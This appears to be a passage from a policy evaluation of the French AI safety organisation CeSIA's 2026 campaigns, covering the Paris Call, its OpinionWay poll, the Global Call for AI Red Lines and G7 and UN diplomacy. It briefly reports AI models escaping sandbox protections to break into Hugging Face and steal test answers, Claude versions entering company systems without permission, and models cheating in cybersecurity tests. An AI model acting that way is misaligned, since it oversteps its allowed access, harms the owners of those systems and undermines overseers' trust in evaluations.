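- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
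- the US Treasury secretary and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD
- the heads of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral
- researchers such as Bengio, and representatives of civil society.

The Élysée did not name the civil society representatives in that list, so it does not show whether CeSIA took part.

The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

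The developers promised to create ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The commitment to outside testing is much weaker, because developers have to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

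Stanciuc reported that CeSIA considered the Call weak, and the text supports that judgment. It sets no penalties and no shared risk thresholds (measurable levels of danger at which a developer must stop or add safeguards). CeSIA had been working on such thresholds since 2024, when it began sharing information about them with the OECD. In March 2026 it helped run a workshop where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies compared their thresholds. Despite CeSIA's good access on this subject, the leaders left thresholds out of the Call.

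The Call came closer to CeSIA's view on open models. In it, developers acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from models, while also defending the benefits of open development. Mistral and Hugging Face signed, although both depend on open models. Their concession does not commit them to anything specific, and no published account credits CeSIA with it.

Other causes are enough to explain the meeting. The signatories presented the Call as part of diplomacy that included the Seoul summit, that year's G7 meeting in Évian and a UN Security Council session in September. They also cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", probably the appeal that France had declined to sign. CeSIA had campaigned for red lines at the UN, so it may have had some indirect influence. Rapid progress in AI during 2026 would have worried the French government in any case.

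Macron now spoke of "real risks to our collective security", whereas the call in February 2025 had been to accelerate. But the government still wanted to promote adoption. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and ministers had justified INESIA in similar terms. The Call is therefore further evidence that French officials accept safety measures that look good for growth. In early December, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

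The signatories promised to create a shared public collection of evaluation results, and whether they do so will be the Call's first practical test. Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so CeSIA will soon have to make its case to a new president.

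## Winning public support and campaigning for red lines

CeSIA hopes public pressure will succeed where private advice has not. For this to work, a video or an article has to worry people, enough people have to care for politicians to notice, and politicians then have to pass binding rules. CeSIA has evidence for the first two steps but much less for the third.

### Reaching the public

In 2024 CeSIA published an op-ed backed by Yoshua Bengio and worked with nine French YouTubers. It estimated that one of the videos had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. Dividing the video's 3 million views by roughly 34 million users gives 9%, but this assumes that each view was a different person in France. If a fifth of the views came from Belgium, Quebec and other places outside France, and the average viewer watched 1.25 times, the video would have reached 1.9 million people in France, or just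 under 6% of users. That is still a very large audience for an organisation with about half a staff position for outreach.

The video's effect on viewers' opinions is harder to judge. CeSIA appears not to have surveyed viewers, and its first detailed opinion poll came in 2026, so it has no earlier figures to compare with.

### The OpinionWay poll

CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter from the spring of 2026, presents the poll's results:

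| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Accelerate AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow AI development strongly or pause it temporarily | 42% |
| Direct AI above all towards safety, rights and ethics | 62% |
| Direct AI above all towards performance and innovation | 21% |
| Worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Worried about losing control of some AI systems | 75% |

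CeSIA's newsletter does not give the survey's sample size or dates. The missing sample size matters little for the main finding, because a typical poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about three points, far less than the gap between 8% and 42%.

A bigger problem is that CeSIA did not report what the other 50% answered on pace. They may have wanted to keep the current speed or slow down a little, or had no opinion. The share who want at least some slowdown could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 92%. CeSIA said accelerated development unites everyone against it, but the published figures do not show a majority for slowing down.

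The wording of some questions also made caution the easy answer. Nearly eight in ten respondents wanted countries to agree on bans where AI endangers people's lives or basic rights. Few people would defend such uses, and the question as CeSIA reports it includes no drawbacks to a ban. The answer "Safety, rights and ethics" combines several concerns. Someone who chose it may have been thinking of deepfakes or biased hiring software rather than the catastrophic risks CeSIA was founded to address.

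CeSIA paid for the poll, so an independent survey that asked the same questions and told respondents about a downside would be better evidence. CeSIA also wrote that citizens in every G7 country find existing law inadequate. If so, the French are not unusual in this view. People can, however, want stricter laws without wanting slower development.

### From opinion to political priority

CeSIA calls the gap between what citizens want and what their institutions do "underexploited". To exploit it, CeSIA needs people who would change their vote over AI, or at least write to their member of parliament. The poll, as published, did not ask respondents to rank AI against pensions, prices or crime.

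CeSIA stresses that voters of all parties support limits on AI. This makes it safer for a politician to back them, but doing so wins a party few votes, because its rivals can adopt the same position without losing voters.

American experience suggests that people are more likely to act on local concerns. In a July 2026 newsletter, CeSIA cited a report that local opposition had blocked or delayed nearly $130 billion of data centre projects in the first quarter of the year. The opponents were mainly concerned about electricity and water, and they had building sites to protest at, which a campaign about losing control of AI lacks.

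In France, events seem to have influenced the government more than public opinion did. The government supported the delay to parts of the AI Act even though the public was already cautious. Its tone changed after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, which the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude also entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot gave these accidents, not public concern, as the reason France took AI to the UN Security Council.

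Public opinion may still affect what a government does after an accident. A minister who knows that voters favour strict rules has less to fear from proposing them. The presidential election in spring 2027 will be a better test of CeSIA's reasoning than the poll, because candidates will have to choose which issues to include in their programmes.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA aimed its largest campaign at governments in general. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN General Assembly. Bengio presented it to the Security Council the same week, in a debate that South Korea's president chaired, according to CADE's *UN Security Council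 holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits. The organisers distinguish between lines on uses, such as letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and lines on what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human permission. They want a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations.

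The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means the signatories may disagree about what to ban. A government could accept a ban on AI that helps terrorists make a virus but reject any limit on its own autonomous weapons.

About 200 people backed the Call at its launch, and more than 300 had done so by 2026, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Several prominent Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed, which is evidence that the idea has support on both sides of the US-China rivalry in AI. CeSIA's recruitment post overstates the seniority of the politicians who signed. It counts 11 former heads of state, whereas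 the campaign's own website counts 11 "former heads of state and ministers". As former officials, they also cannot commit their countries to red lines.

### The 2026 plan

In December 2025, CeSIA set out a plan to turn the signatures into an agreement, with one track for AI companies and one for states.

The first track was to get companies to use common risk thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers had promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, but each company set its own. CeSIA's example was AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's was a twofold one. If a model made research three times faster, Anthropic would have to add safeguards, while OpenAI could continue without adding any.

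CeSIA planned workshops where company safety teams would agree on common definitions. It wanted regulators to then adopt these definitions, particularly through the part of the EU's Code of Practice that requires companies to define acceptable risk.

Events in early 2026 supported the case for common rules. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise never to train or release a model without sufficient safeguards, because of competitive pressure, according to a report cited in CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. That spring, the company restricted access to its model Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in common software. This caution gained very little time. About two weeks later, according to CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge*, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which experts judged to be as capable as Mythos.

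The second track was to find a "champion state" to sponsor red lines at the UN. CeSIA thought France was ideal because it held the G7 presidency in 2026, had influence over EU regulation and was a permanent member of the Security Council.

The G7 presidency was the best of these reasons, since the host country shapes the agenda. The permanent seat on the Security Council matters less for CeSIA's main goal, a resolution of the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto. France's influence in the EU could help or hurt the campaign, because France had often used it to loosen the rules on AI.

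CeSIA also had fallback plans. If no state came forward, it would focus on the companies, and if the companies refused, it would ask regulators to impose thresholds. If the great powers blocked a global agreement, it would try to form a smaller group of willing countries.

### What the diplomatic year produced

In February, more than 80 countries sent delegations to an AI summit in New Delhi, but the final declaration made every measure voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. CeSIA helped run a workshop on red lines alongside the summit.

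France had promised to use its G7 presidency to work towards an international consensus on AI safety. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* puts safe AI first among its digital priorities. On 29 May the G7 digital ministers acknowledged that criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons. They also agreed to start discussing how to make AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. This is a modest version of what CeSIA wanted from its first track. The ministers' declaration does not mention red lines or loss of control. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) presents the protection of minors as the main point of agreement.

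CeSIA wanted the G7 leaders, at their June summit in Évian, to commit to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which they would use only after an extreme warning sign or if AI crossed a red line. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) contains no such commitment. The leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and cybersecurity experts to share more information.

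The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders on the last day of their summit to discuss access to the most advanced models and threats to national security, according to the G7 Research Group. Access was urgent because the US government had cut other countries off from the best American models days earlier, as Kirton (2026) explained in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. The leaders discussed a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). So France's allies were mostly worried about having too little access to advanced AI at a summit on which CeSIA had placed much of its hope.

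This was a real loss because G7 promises carry some weight, even though they are not binding. Kirton puts members' compliance with past AI and quantum computing commitments at 74%, and the United States' at 76%.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, went better. CeSIA spoke to more than 1,000 participants at one of its preparatory consultations. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists red lines among the subjects for states to discuss. CeSIA analysed the 1,534 written contributions to the Dialogue and found that 73% mentioned safety and that more favoured binding measures than voluntary ones, even among companies. But people who write to a UN consultation on AI governance are likely to want some governance, so these findings are weak evidence of what governments would sign.

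In September France held the rotating presidency of the Security Council and called a meeting on AI, where Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. 尚 and 谭 (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each country to set its own controls. The United States or Russia could veto a binding Council resolution.

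France had taken on part of the role CeSIA had in mind. It used its position to raise the loss of control of AI with the world's governments, and in November President Macron brought leaders and companies together at the Élysée. He said they had agreed to improve independent public assessments of AI risks, share alerts about serious incidents and hold developers accountable, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). But France does not appear to have proposed a list of prohibitions or sponsored a General Assembly resolution on red lines. Barrot called the September meeting a first step in an effort that would "take time".

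CeSIA's plan listed seven levels of success, which make it possible to judge the year by the organisation's own standard.

| Level | Goal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn from the work and share the lessons | Reached, as almost any serious effort would |
| 2 | Make ministers and diplomats more aware of AI risks | Reached, mostly because of Mythos and the summer's accidents |
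| 3 | Establish that risk thresholds need international coordination | Partly reached, through the G7 ministers' discussions |
| 4 | Define thresholds precisely enough to use | Partly reached, with draft prohibitions but no common measurements |
| 5 | Get safety-conscious companies to adopt the same thresholds | No public sign |
| 6 | Obtain a G7 statement or UN resolution that mentions red lines | Apparently not reached |
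| 7 | Obtain a UN resolution that opens negotiations | Apparently not reached |

The fourth level depends on CeSIA's technical work. The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months, and its organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" in each, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and children's safety. The same campaign convened all the workshops, which weakens the agreement as evidence. CeSIA also helped write the red lines in a model treaty that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in July. Negotiators could start from that text, but they would still have to decide how to measure whether a system had crossed a line.

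The Paris Call from the Élysée meeting may be the closest thing to a sixth-level result. One of the Global Call's example red lines would ban AI systems that humans cannot immediately shut down. In Paris, the developers made a similar but voluntary promise to create ways to shut down their models, with no ban on models that lack them.

CeSIA said that reaching the third or fourth level would already have substantial value, and by that standard 2026 was a partial success. The Global Call had a much more ambitious goal, an enforceable international agreement, which was still far off less than a month before the deadline.

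### Objections to red lines

Opponents of the campaign argue that red lines would hurt competitiveness. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the Assemblée nationale in spring 2026 that European regulation was too "lourde" (heavy). The American government makes a similar case against slowing down.

CeSIA replies with the example of aviation. European rules require that any failure capable of destroying a large aircraft have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and CeSIA argues that the industry grew because of such standards. But passengers need to trust aircraft and can see when they crash, whereas people may happily use a chatbot without seeing the risks its maker is taking in its laboratory. A better reply is that an international rule would bind competitors equally, and that the strictest limits would affect the leading American companies before Mistral. That reply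 fails under CeSIA's fallback plan, in which only a few willing countries would sign.

Enforcement is the harder problem. The campaign points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspection would be harder for AI, because chemical stockpiles can be counted and weighed, while anyone can copy a model that its developer has released for download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented a downloadable model close in capability to the best American ones, without publishing any safety evaluation. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

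Lisa Thee, who works on responsible AI, argues in *Be a good AI ancestor* (Help Net Security, 2026) that cybersecurity already offers a method for red lines: define each one, test for it and demand proof of compliance. This could work for companies that cooperate, but only if the tests are reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every advanced model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises. Red lines can probably be enforced against a few large developers, because their computing centres are hard to hide, but enforcement is much harder once a dangerous model is public.

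Even a good treaty could come too late. In *Téléphone rouge*, CeSIA admits that diplomacy is better suited to nuclear weapons, which countries build over decades, than to AI, which advances in months. It still thinks rivals can cooperate when they share a danger, and cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a ban, because neither side has to give anything up.

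Other critics worry that talk of future catastrophes distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. CeSIA saw a risk that its campaigning would set people who work on AI ethics against those who work on AI safety. The Global Call tries to avoid this. Its examples include mass surveillance, sexual images of children and AI systems that pretend to be human. Its signatories include Laurence Devillers, a French AI professor, and the head of Reporters Without Borders.

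The G7's record in 2026 gives little support to the fear that warnings about future AI risks distract governments from present harms. The leaders adopted a separate text on protecting minors online, in which the G7 Research Group counted 14 commitments, but gave frontier AI only one paragraph in their growth statement. Governments found it easier to act on a harm that parents can already see. CeSIA may face the opposite danger, that governments presented with a broad list of red lines will agree on the familiar items and leave out loss of control.
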